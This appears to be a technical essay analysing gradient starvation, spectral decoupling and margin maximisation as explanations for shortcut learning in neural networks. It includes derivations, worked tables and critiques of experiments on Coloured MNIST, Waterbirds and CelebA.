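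*SpurAudio* (2026) reports a related pattern in sound classification, where the shortcut is background noise. It fits classifiers to the outputs of different layers and compares their accuracy on familiar and changed backgrounds. The accuracy gap was already present at the first layer and grew to about ten percentage points in the final representation. A changed background can reduce accuracy without erasing the core feature, so the gap is evidence of where the shortcut is, but only indirect evidence of whether the core feature is missing.

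The refitting test can also miss a feature that is present. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds that linear classifiers fitted to a frozen representation can favour simple features. Whitening the representation first gives all directions the same variance and removes correlations between them, which can make these classifiers considerably more robust. A core feature with little variance may therefore seem absent when an ordinary classifier is fitted, but become usable after whitening. Kirichenko and colleagues rescaled each number in the representation but did not remove the correlations, so their results may understate what the networks had learned.

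### Which version of the claim survives?

It is plausible that a network never learns the suppressed feature if hardly any training examples require it. This is the case for the vehicle dominoes and for the multi-view theorem, where too few examples need the second feature for the network to learn it. If the shortcut fails on even a small share of examples and there is enough data, networks usually do learn the core feature, although the shortcut can delay this considerably.

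The strong claim, that starvation keeps a network from learning a feature at all, often doesn't apply to pretrained networks. A network that could recognise birds before it was trained on Waterbirds doesn't need to learn them from the gradient that remains after it learns to use the background. Starvation might still stop it from refining those features or giving them enough weight, but the benchmark results so far can't distinguish this from the effect of fitting the final layer to unbalanced data.

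## What does spectral decoupling change in training?

Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In the kernel regime this removes starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, because strengthening one direction no longer changes the trained network's response to another. It does this by pulling every training example towards the same margin, much as squared error does. The penalty therefore doesn't help the network learn a feature that isn't needed to make the margins equal.

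### The penalty and the intuition behind it

The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared logits, in place of weight decay:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ fᵢ²

Labels are +1 or −1, so the squared logit equals the squared margin, and each example contributes log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m². Cross-entropy falls as the margin grows, while the penalty rises. Their sum is lowest at a finite margin m*, where

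σ(−m*) = λm*

Solving this equation for a few values of λ gives:

| λ | Margin m* | Probability of the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

Beyond m*, extra confidence increases the loss even when the network is right.

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the idea with a single example partway through training. The network can lower its loss on that example by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the learned feature also makes the network overconfident on all the other examples that have it, which increases the penalty, so learning a new feature becomes the better option.

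Spectral decoupling favors learning a new feature over strengthening an old one only in some cases, because its penalty depends on the total logit, regardless of which feature produced it. The new feature incurs a smaller penalty only if it raises the margins that are still too low without also raising those that are already high enough. If both features occur in exactly the same examples, the penalty doesn't favor the new one.

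### Why the strengths cancel

In the kernel derivation, where m = Gθ and G = U S Vᵀ, the squared margins and the squared responses zⱼ have the same sum. The two penalties can therefore both be written in terms of the responses:

weight decay: (λ/2) Σⱼ zⱼ²/sⱼ²

spectral decoupling: (λ/2) Σⱼ zⱼ²

Weight decay penalizes a response of a given size nine times as much along a direction of strength 2 as along one of strength 6, while spectral decoupling penalizes it equally along both. Spectral decoupling does this by scaling the penalty on weight movement along each direction by the square of that direction's strength, which cancels the advantage of a strong direction.

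The rest of the derivation follows the same steps as for weight decay, with a variable αᵢ for each example that equals its error signal at the optimum. For a given α, the best weights are now

θ = (1/λ) V S⁻² Vᵀ Gᵀ α

and the margins they produce are

Gθ = (1/λ) U S² S⁻² Uᵀ α = α/λ

Under weight decay, the matrix U S² Uᵀ remained in this expression and mixed the examples together. Here it disappears, and gradient ascent on the dual problem becomes

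dαᵢ/dt = η [ log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) − αᵢ/λ ]

Each αᵢ now evolves alone. Neither the other examples nor the strengths appear in its equation.

Pezeshki and colleagues write that this holds for any initial coupling, without simplifying assumptions. But S⁻² exists only if every strength is nonzero, and the cancellation also requires U Uᵀ to be the identity matrix. Both conditions hold only if G has as many nonzero strengths as there are training examples. The network must therefore have at least as many weights as examples, and no example's gradient can be a linear combination of the others'.

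A network with far more weights than examples can often meet this condition. It can't if the training set contains the same photograph twice with opposite labels, because one margin is then always the negative of the other, so the two can't both equal m*.

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) studies linear classifiers with a broad class of convex logit penalties, including the squared one. When there are more examples than input dimensions, the classifier usually can't give every example the same margin, so training clusters the margins as tightly as possible around m*. For normally distributed data, the paper proves that the learned weights point in the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that maximizes the average margin relative to the spread. The strength of the penalty then affects only the size of the weights, so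 it doesn't change how inputs are classified.

### Every training example gets the same margin

When the rank condition holds, every αᵢ follows the same equation and ends at the same value. Every training example therefore ends with margin m*, even if it is unusual or no shortcut fits it.

The response to direction j is then m* times the sum of column j of U. In the earlier two-example calculation, the columns were (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), with sums of 1.4 and 0.2. With λ = 1, m* is 0.401, so the responses are 0.56 and 0.08 whatever the strengths are:

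| s₁ | Weight decay: z₁ and z₂ | Ratio | Spectral decoupling: z₁ and z₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 and 0.209 | 7 | 0.56 and 0.080 | 7 |
| 6 | 3.62 and 0.155 | 23 | 0.56 and 0.080 | 7 |
| 20 | 6.48 and 0.048 | 135 | 0.56 and 0.080 | 7 |

Spectral decoupling restores the ratio between the weak and strong responses that weight decay gives when the two directions are equally strong. At these settings, it makes the weak response larger than under weight decay only when direction 1 is very strong (s₁ above about 13). At s₁ = 6, it cuts the weak response to about half its value under weight decay, but the weak response still gains relative to the strong one, which falls by much more.

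The comparison is a little unfair, however, because λ scales a different penalty in each loss. Reducing λ to 0.027 in spectral decoupling brings the strong response back to 3.62, its value under weight decay at s₁ = 6. The weak response is then 0.52, more than three times its value under weight decay.

### The path is still coupled

As with weight decay, the dual equation doesn't describe the path that training takes. Gradient descent on the weights changes the responses at the rate

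dzⱼ/dt = sⱼ² [ (Uᵀα)ⱼ − λzⱼ ]

where αᵢ is σ(−mᵢ) throughout. Each error signal still depends on the example's whole margin, and so on every direction that affects it. The network also still learns strong directions faster. In the two-example case with s₁ = 6, direction 1 starts with the same 63-fold lead in speed as under weight decay.

Weight decay and spectral decoupling differ later in training. Suppose the network has finished adjusting direction 1 but has not yet moved along direction 2. With λ = 1, the push on direction 2, (Uᵀα)₂, has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 under weight decay but is still almost exactly 0.10 under spectral decoupling. Moving along direction 2 corrects the margins that direction 1 alone produces, lowering example 1's from 0.45 and raising example 2's from 0.34.

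A weaker penalty gives less protection against starvation. With λ = 0.01, the push under spectral decoupling falls to 0.03, which is still about ten times as large as under weight decay. So the penalty can keep some gradient available for the weak direction, but it doesn't fully prevent starvation during training.

Near the end of training, the directions become independent, and the response along each one approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the square of that direction's strength, much as under squared error. Pezeshki and colleagues accurately write in an online explainer that the penalty decouples the fixed points, but if training stops early, the network may not get near them.

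### Variants

For the CelebA hair-colour task, Pezeshki and colleagues use a different penalty, which pulls the logits towards a number γ instead of zero:

(λ/2) Σᵢ (fᵢ − γ)²

Each class has its own λ and γ, because one class has 5.65 times as many examples as the other. The search selected λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for the larger class, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for the smaller one. With a single logit, these settings would give blond examples, the smaller class, a margin of about 4.0 and the others about 1.55. The penalty still decouples the examples, but margins are equal only within a class.

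This flexibility requires tuning four numbers instead of one. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) found that small changes to these numbers could noticeably reduce accuracy, although the plain penalty did not help at all in the same test.

With more than two classes, the network has one logit per class, and the penalty covers all of them. Pezeshki and colleagues sketch how to extend the dual argument, but a single example is easier to analyze. Setting the slope to zero gives the correct class a logit of (1 − p)/λ, where p is its probability, and gives every other class the same negative logit. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the correct logit is 4.69, the other nine are −0.52, and p is about 95%. Beck and colleagues describe the same arrangement geometrically, as a symmetric simplex whose corners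 are the target logits for each class. For three classes, the simplex is a triangle.

Pezeshki and colleagues also delayed the penalty in their experiment on coloured digits, training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 450 of 2,000 steps. They chose this starting point through a search that used the test data. It coincided with the start of ordinary overfitting, so they suggest that one might be able to choose it without test data.

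In the kernel theory, training reaches the same end point no matter when the penalty starts, so the theory gives no reason to delay it. A delay may still matter in an ordinary network, whose features change during training, or when training stops well before the end point.

### A training step

The method needs only one extra term in the loss and almost no extra computation. This version adapts pseudocode from Pohjonen and colleagues and adds the optional delay:

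```
for step, (inputs, labels) in enumerate(batches):
    logits = network(inputs)
    loss = average(cross_entropy(logits, labels))
    if step >= start_step:
        loss = loss + (lam / 2) * average(logits ** 2)
    compute gradients of loss
    update weights, with weight decay set to 0
```

The penalty averages over classes as well as examples. In a two-class network with two outputs, the logits end up equal and opposite, each half the size of the margin. The penalty on a given margin is then a quarter of what the single-logit formula gives for the same λ, so one can't copy λ directly from one implementation to another.

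Pohjonen and colleagues turn weight decay off when they use the spectral decoupling penalty, as the derivation requires. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* keeps weight decay and tunes it together with the penalty. With a weight decay coefficient μ, the combined penalty on a response zⱼ is (λ + μ/sⱼ²)zⱼ²/2. This depends on the strength sⱼ, so the decoupling is no longer exact, though it may be close if μ is small.

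### How different is it from squared error?

When the rank condition holds, squared error without weight decay also gives every example the same margin, which is 1. In the kernel model, gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the training gradients, and only one such combination produces equal margins of a given size. If spectral decoupling and squared error both start from zero weights and train to convergence, they therefore reach the same weights up to a factor of m* and classify every new input identically.

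In the setting where Pezeshki and colleagues derive spectral decoupling, it has no lasting advantage over squared error. Their main reservation about squared error is that it needs a target, but spectral decoupling needs one too, since the choice of λ sets one target margin for every example.

Squared error and spectral decoupling differ before training ends and when the model cannot give all examples equal margins. An example with a margin of −5 has an error signal of 6 under squared error but only about 1.04 under spectral decoupling with λ = 0.01, so badly misclassified examples have less influence under spectral decoupling. Real networks also change their features during training, and the two losses may lead them to learn different features.

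### Earlier penalties on confidence

The idea of limiting a network's confidence predates the theory of gradient starvation. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing, which replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one to stop the largest logit from growing far above the rest. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1 and two classes, the target probability is 95% instead of 100%. This corresponds to a margin of 2.94, which is also the target of spectral decoupling with λ = 0.017.

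Beck and colleagues treat label smoothing and the squared penalty as instances of one method because both give each example a loss with a finite minimum. The strengths cancel for any such loss, so the decoupling isn't specific to the squared penalty. Label smoothing would therefore also remove starvation in the kernel model, by the formal definition and under the same rank condition.

The closest predecessor is logit squeezing. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried to protect networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. They first penalised differences between the logits of randomly paired images, which worked surprisingly well. They suspected that this worked by making the logits smaller, so they then penalised the size of the logits directly, which did better still on handwritten digits.

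Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write this penalty as β times the unsquared norm of all the logits in a batch. This matters for the theory because, without the square, the penalty on one example depends on the logits of the others in its batch. They also found that the penalty needed random noise in the training images to work well. With β = 2 and no noise, the network reached only 63% training accuracy on handwritten digits and classified none of the attacked digits correctly. With noise, it classified about 76% of the attacked digits correctly.

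*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes logit squeezing and weight decay as particularly closely related, since both shrink the logits. Both do reduce the logits' overall size, but Pezeshki and colleagues showed that the two penalties divide the shrinkage differently between strong and weak directions.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* attributes the benefits of spectral decoupling to equal margins, which may favour core features, rather than to decoupled directions. It gives the same explanation for three other losses that, like spectral decoupling, decrease as the margin grows to a threshold and increase beyond it.

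### What the penalty cannot do

Spectral decoupling can't separate features that always occur together in the training data. If two such features have sizes 10 and 1, gradient descent still gives the weaker one about 1% of the logit, as it does under the other losses.

Spectral decoupling can even reduce what a classifier learns about a rarer feature when some examples contain only the more common one. In the spam filter with "lottery" in one spam message in ten, the best weight on "lottery" under spectral decoupling is exactly zero, as it was under squared error, because the link alone gives every spam message the same margin. If we average the loss over the spam messages and set λ = 0.01, a linear classifier with weight decay ends with a weight of 3.34 on the link and 0.26 on "lottery". With spectral decoupling, the weights are 3.36 and 0. Tachet des Combes and colleagues first proved starvation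 for this case.

The same problem arises in the chess book example. A network can reach the ideal margin on every puzzle by reading the arrows. After that, learning chess would not lower the penalised loss any further.

Exceptions change this, because a network that used only the shortcut would give them negative margins. But the network can raise those margins either by learning the core feature or by memorising the exceptions. Beck and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier whose inputs contain one perfectly reliable feature and many dimensions of random noise. When there are more examples than dimensions, only the reliable feature can make all the margins equal, so the classifier ignores the noise. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, it also uses the noise. Equal margins are therefore easiest to reach when a network has many weights per example, but they are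 then the weakest evidence of which features it has learned.

The penalty also does not treat a core feature differently from a shortcut, because it depends only on the logits. It reduces the advantage of whichever direction is stronger. If direction 1 in the two-example case were the core feature, lowering the ratio from 23 to 7 would make the network rely relatively more on the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues state that the penalised network still learns the colour of their coloured digits, but also learns the shape. They add in their explainer that whether learning more features helps depends on the task and on assumptions about the test data.

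## Does starvation or margin maximisation better explain reliance on shortcuts?

The main alternative to starvation is the theory that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the max-margin solution, which can favour a shortcut however long training lasts. This theory is right about some datasets, but it doesn't explain the experiment used to introduce it, whose results fit starvation better. Sometimes neither explanation is needed, because using the shortcut is the best way to predict the training labels.

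### Why the max-margin solution can favour a shortcut

The max-margin solution is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights keep growing under gradient descent on cross-entropy, while their proportions gradually approach those of the max-margin solution.

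Large features have an advantage because they need only small weights. A feature of size 10 produces a margin of 1 with a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared length of the weight vector. A feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues use this to explain shortcut learning in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They train a linear classifier on 300 inputs of three kinds:

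- The core feature always equals the label y.
- The shortcut equals 10y in 90% of the training examples and −10y in the exceptions.
- The other 298 inputs are random noise.

In the test data, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time, but the core feature still predicts the label perfectly. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the classifier got every training example right, with a loss of around 10^−9, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and about 30% of the others.

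Their Theorem 1 shows that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions are rare enough, noise inputs numerous enough and the shortcut large enough. The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the core feature:

1. A small weight on the shortcut fits the majority but gives the exceptions negative margins.
2. To fix the exceptions, multiply each one's noise by its label, add the results together, and use a small multiple of the sum as the noise weights.
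3. Each exception's noise matches its own part of the sum, so its margin rises in proportion to d, the number of noise inputs. For the majority, the products are random and largely cancel, leaving a change of only about √(kd), where k is the number of exceptions.

The classifier has therefore memorised the exceptions without much harm to the majority. Its squared length is roughly 4k/d + 1/B², where B is the size of the shortcut. The proof then shows that any classifier that relies more on the core feature must be longer.

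For example, suppose there are 20,000 training examples, ten exceptions, 10,000 noise inputs and a shortcut of size 10. The constructed classifier then has a squared length of about 0.02, allowing for random fluctuations. A classifier using only the core feature would have a squared length of 1, and a bound from the proof implies that any classifier relying more on the core feature than on the shortcut has a squared length of at least about 0.22. The max-margin solution therefore relies more on the shortcut, even though there are more examples than weights.

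The formal theorem covers far less than this example suggests. With the constants in the proof, for the theorem to apply to a dataset with more examples than weights, the dataset would need over 100 million examples, and exceptions would have to be rarer than one in 100 million. Those constants are surely much larger than necessary, but the theorem does not cover a dataset with 10% exceptions.

### Does this explain the original experiment?

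Margin maximisation doesn't explain the reliance on the shortcut in this experiment, which had about 100 exceptions and only 298 noise inputs. A short calculation shows that, at that ratio, the max-margin solution relies more on the core feature.

Let c be the weight on the core feature. Because this feature always equals the label, the optimality conditions make c equal to the squared length of the full weight vector. The core weight contributes c² to that squared length, so the noise weights have a squared length of at most c − c². This is at most 1/4, so their length is at most 1/2.

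Multiplying each exception's noise by its label and averaging over the 100 exceptions gives a vector of length about √(298/100), or 1.73, so the noise weights can add at most 0.86 to the exceptions' average margin. Every exception needs a margin of at least 1, and the shortcut only lowers it, so the core feature must add at least 0.14 more than the shortcut subtracts.

The max-margin solution would thus classify more than half of the test examples correctly, but the trained classifier classified less than 40% correctly. Training had not brought the classifier close to the max-margin solution, whichever optimiser was used. By the same calculation, the shortcut can outweigh the core feature in the max-margin solution only if there are at least about four noise inputs per exception.

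Soudry and colleagues found that the proportions of the weights approach their limit extremely slowly, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. A training loss of 10^−9 therefore doesn't mean that training has finished.

Starvation explains the result better. In this task, the gradient on the core weight equals the average error signal, which is almost equal to the loss when the loss is tiny. The gradient was therefore about 10^−9 by the end of training. With a learning rate of 1, another 50,000 steps would raise the core weight by no more than 0.00005.

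The shortcut had removed most of the error signal from the majority, and memorised noise had removed it from the exceptions. Noise therefore caused part of the loss of signal that the usual account of starvation attributes to the shortcut. When Puli and colleagues did a run with 200 inputs instead of 300, which makes the exceptions harder to memorise, the classifier still gave the shortcut some weight but reached 100% test accuracy.

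### Equal margins and the objection to starvation theory

Puli and colleagues argue that training should aim for equal margins instead of large ones. According to their Theorem 2, a linear classifier uses only the core feature if it gives all the training examples in this task the same positive margin and there are more examples than weights.

The proof works by elimination. For the margins to be equal, the noise weights must be zero, because with more examples than weights, random noise has no chance of adding exactly the right amount to every margin. The shortcut's weight must also be zero, because the shortcut adds to the majority's margins and subtracts from the exceptions'.

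Spectral decoupling pulls the margins towards a common value, and it reached 100% test accuracy on this task. But the starvation paper's proof of starvation relies on Lemma 1, and this task violates the lemma's assumption that each direction mainly affects a single example. For a linear classifier, that assumption means that different examples have almost no overlap. In this task, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have a dot product of 101, plus a random contribution from the noise.

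An overlap of 101 is only about a quarter of each example's squared length of around 400, but hundreds of examples overlap in this way, so the violation is real. Puli and colleagues conclude that the theory of starvation doesn't explain why its own remedy works here, but that equal margins do.

Their conclusion is right, but not because of Lemma 1. Pezeshki and colleagues use the lemma to prove that starvation occurs, but they derive spectral decoupling without it. That derivation fails here because it needs at least as many weights as examples, and there are 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Spectral decoupling works anyway because a classifier that uses only the core feature can give every example the ideal margin. No classifier can have a lower penalised loss, and by Theorem 2 no other linear classifier can have one as low.

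Equal margins explain less about larger networks. Puli and colleagues also trained a network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each. With ordinary training, test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 passes through the data, while spectral decoupling and three similar losses reached 100%.

With about 20,000 weights, that network could probably equalise the margins in many ways, so Theorem 2 can't explain why it relied on the core feature. Puli and colleagues accept that something else must determine which equal-margin solution the network learns. One candidate is the stronger error signal that the penalty preserves during training.

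### How could an experiment separate the two accounts?

The two accounts overlap. In the kernel derivation, weight decay favours strong directions for the same reason that the max-margin solution favours large features. For a linear classifier, the direction of the solution under weight decay approaches that of the max-margin solution as the penalty approaches zero, so the two theories describe the same path of solutions at different penalty strengths.

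Both can therefore explain the results when Puli and colleagues added weight decay to a version of their task with 800 inputs. A penalty of 10^−8 raised test accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties reduced it below its level with no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights makes the model more likely to rely on the large shortcut.

Starvation predicts that if training could continue without the gradient fading, the classifier would go on to learn the core feature, whereas margin maximisation predicts that it would still rely on the shortcut wherever the max-margin solution does.

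One way to test this is to give every gradient step the same length, so that a small error signal no longer slows training. With 1,000 examples and 300 inputs per example, the max-margin solution favours the core feature, so reliance on the shortcut should eventually disappear. With 3,000 inputs per example and the same 1,000 examples, the max-margin solution should favour the shortcut, and longer training wouldn't help. If both predictions held, starvation would explain reliance on the shortcut with 300 inputs, and margin maximisation would explain it with 3,000.

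Another useful test would be to give the exceptions more weight in the loss. This changes the error signals but, as Puli and colleagues note, not the max-margin solution. A benefit that persisted after very long training would count against margin maximisation, while a temporary one would suggest that the path training takes matters more than the solution it approaches.

The closest existing test is LaBonte and Muthukumar's theoretical model, in which the network is trained on fresh examples at every step and so can't memorise the exceptions. The data contain every combination of core feature and shortcut. Relying on the shortcut lowers the margins of the exceptions, so it shouldn't help the network maximise its smallest margin. LaBonte and Muthukumar accordingly describe the max-margin classifier as a network that uses only the core feature.

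Yet in their theorem, the network keeps relying on the shortcut because the error signal fades, which margin maximisation can't explain. The theorem covers extremely rare exceptions and a limited period of training.

Results on real photographs are harder to interpret. On the CelebA hair-colour task, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay could alter worst-group accuracy under standard training by more than 20 percentage points. The best network came from the 13th pass of a run with larger values of both. At that point, the loss was about 0.4 on the examples the shortcut fits and about the same on the exceptions.

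They attribute the improvement to the similar margins of the two groups. But an example with a loss of 0.4 also has an error signal of about 0.33, which leaves plenty of gradient for learning hair colour, so starvation would predict the same improvement.

### When using the shortcut is the best prediction

Both accounts are meant to explain why a network would use a shortcut when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. Often the core feature isn't perfectly predictive, at least as the network represents it.

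Suppose a network can tell from the bird itself whether it is a land bird or a water bird 90% of the time, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. If the classes are equally common, the background is right in 68% of the cases where it disagrees with the network's reading of the bird. The network should then follow the background in those cases, at least on data like these. Better optimisation or unlimited data of the same kind would not make it rely less on the background unless they also helped it to recognise the birds.

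This explanation may even apply to CelebA, where Puli and colleagues treat hair colour as determining the label. They trained a network on a balanced subset in which gender was no longer a shortcut, but the network's worst-group accuracy was only 89%. Many of the errors were on images with questionable labels, including a blond man labelled "not blond" and a woman without blond hair labelled "blond".

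If labelling mistakes often follow that pattern, gender helps to predict the label even for a network that detects hair colour perfectly. Two photographs are not enough to establish that they do, but relabelling a sample would be an easy way to check.

A more recent study tests whether margin maximisation is the only cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on data that form clusters, most of which follow the shortcut. Under squared error, if the directions from the origin to the cluster centres are at right angles, the size of the weight on each direction is

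πμ / (v + πμ²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, μ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within the clusters. Take a shortcut cluster with 90% of the examples and another with 10%, both at distance 1:

| Variance within clusters | Weight on the common direction | Weight on the rare direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

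The network neglects the rare direction only when the data are noisy. Squared error doesn't push margins towards infinity, and it removes starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, so neither margin maximisation nor starvation explains the difference in the first row. These weights give the lowest loss a linear classifier can reach. Using a rare feature lowers the average error by less than using a common one, but adds just as much noise to every output.

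Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, the relative weights approach those under squared error. In their experiment with a two-layer ReLU network and four clusters, the weights had roughly reached this limit at λ = 1. Controlling the margins therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier stops favouring the shortcut.

This is compatible with Theorem 2, where the core feature has no noise and can give every example exactly the same margin. The features of real photographs probably vary more from image to image, so the clustered data is more realistic in this respect.

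The same paper reports that, in networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels match the strongest directions of the kernel better than the true labels do. This would help explain why networks learn shortcuts quickly. But Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels using the network's predictions on test images, and that choice may account for some of the match.

### Do shortcut solutions fill more of the parameter space?

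Another explanation is that most of the networks that fit the training data use the shortcut. For example, a linear classifier might have two features, of sizes 10 and 1, that each predict the label perfectly. If we draw the two weights at random from the same normal distribution, instead of learning them by gradient descent, and keep only the classifiers that get every example right, about 94% of them rely more on the larger feature.

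In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in deep networks. They trained the networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where these cues pointed to different labels. Three quite different architectures all relied on colour more than any other cue, and two of them used almost nothing else.

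To compare how common the solutions were, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to rely on a particular cue, shifted their weights at random, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts, while the others came to rely more on colour. Most networks along the paths of near-zero loss from a colour-based network to an orientation-based one also relied on colour.

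They attribute this to simplicity. As a rough measure of a cue's complexity, they found the smallest network that could learn it with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the order in which one of the architectures preferred the cues. The theoretical argument is that a network with random weights is exponentially less likely to compute a complex function than a simple one. But the inequality behind it only sets an upper limit on how common a function can be, so it doesn't prove that every simple function is common. It also applies to randomly chosen weights, and gradient descent doesn't choose weights at random.

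The retraining experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it used gradient descent. A network may return to relying on colour because colour-based solutions fill most of the surrounding parameter space, or because it relearns colour fastest, leaving little error signal for learning other cues. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead. Starvation predicts this too, since colour would no longer reduce the error first.

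Puli and colleagues object that simplicity explains what a network learns early but not why it fails to learn a more predictive feature later. This is a fair criticism of simplicity as a complete explanation, but simplicity could still determine which feature the network learns first, while starvation delays the rest. One could measure the contribution of parameter space alone by drawing small networks at random, keeping those that fit the ambiguous images, and counting how many rely on colour. If gradient descent produced a much larger share of colour-reliant networks, the difference would have to come from training.

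## Does spectral decoupling reduce reliance on shortcuts?

In several tests, including CelebA and Waterbirds, spectral decoupling has raised accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails, but it made no difference in others. The largest gains came when researchers chose its settings using data in which the shortcut fails. Some of the improvement on CelebA seems to come from labelling more faces "blond", which can happen without the network relying less on gender.

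### The coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues first tested the penalty on the two-moons data. With it, the boundary again curved between the crescents and was further from the training points. So the penalty can make a network use a second feature, but this example has no shortcut that later fails.

Colored MNIST tests whether a network relies on colour as a shortcut when classifying handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in another, but in only 10% of the test images.

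Pezeshki and colleagues merged the two training sets and averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM and REx compare the two training sets to find features that work equally well in both. Spectral decoupling did about as well without using information about which set an image came from.

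Pezeshki and colleagues tested what the networks had learned using digits without colour, coloured digits, blank grey images, and images with colour but no digit. On the images with only colour, the standard network and the penalised one both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule, which is nearly always wrong in the test. Of the two, only the standard network was completely certain of its answers. An IRM network scored 49.6%, which means it ignored colour.

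*Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks* concludes that the penalised network learned both features, and that shape outweighed colour in the test. The second conclusion needs more explanation than the paper gives.

### Why learning both features is not enough

If the two training sets are equally large, colour matches the training label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Only colour matches the label in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of the training images, and only shape matches it in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%. When the two point to different labels, colour is therefore right about 65% of the time. A network that made the best use of both features would follow colour every time, and would score 85% in training and 10% in the test.

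The penalty does not change which answer is best. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind have the label +1 with probability p. The penalised loss on them is lowest at the logit f that satisfies

σ(f) + λf = p

The left side equals one half when f is zero and rises with f, so the best logit is positive exactly when p is above one half. The penalty brings the logit closer to zero but never changes its sign. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and enough training, spectral decoupling would also score 10%.

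Learning both features therefore cannot by itself explain the 68.4%. To reach that score, a network has to follow shape in about 90% of the test images where the features conflict, compared with about 21% for the standard network's score of 23.7%. The penalised network's training accuracy is also only 70.0%, below the 85% it would get from using colour alone. It gives colour less weight than the training data justify, which happens to suit this test.

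The confidence measurements are consistent with this. On blank images that showed only colour, the penalised network's predictions had an average entropy of 0.41. If this is in natural units, it corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to how often colour is right in training. To follow shape in most of the conflicts, the network must give it even more weight than colour, although shape is right only 75% of the time. But blank images are unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence on them is only a rough guide.

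Equal margins don't explain the result either. A large network could memorise the wrong labels and give every training image the same positive margin, but its training accuracy would then be 100%. The penalised network had probably learned shape but not yet reached the best balance between the two features. If so, the result would depend heavily on when the penalty starts and when training stops.

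Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose the penalty's starting point and the other settings. They acknowledge that such tuning is unrealistic in general, and reasonably present the result as a sign that the penalty offers some control over which features a network learns. But the result doesn't show that someone who knew only the training data would have found those settings.

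### Repeating the test

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, ran their own version of the experiment. They tried five penalty strengths and used the test data to choose the best strength and stopping point. Spectral decoupling reached 49.8% accuracy when training started from random weights, no better than guessing. It reached 65.5%, close to the original result, when it followed a period of standard training. Standard training alone reached 27.3%.

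The length of that first period mattered for all the competitive methods they tested, and making it too long could lower performance by more than 20 percentage points. This fits the idea that success depends on intervening at the right moment in training.

They also started from a network that ignored colour because it had been trained on images without any. Further training with a strong penalty made it rely more on colour, as the calculation above predicts.

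In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a representation that contained several useful features, froze it, and trained a classifier on top. The classifier scored 70.4% with spectral decoupling and 35.6% without. Since the representation was frozen, the penalty must have changed how the classifier used the existing features rather than helping the network learn new ones.

On a version of the task in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour does, the same procedure gave 81.9% with the penalty and 71.7% without it. Shape also predicts the test labels well, so this gain is less puzzling than the one on the original task.

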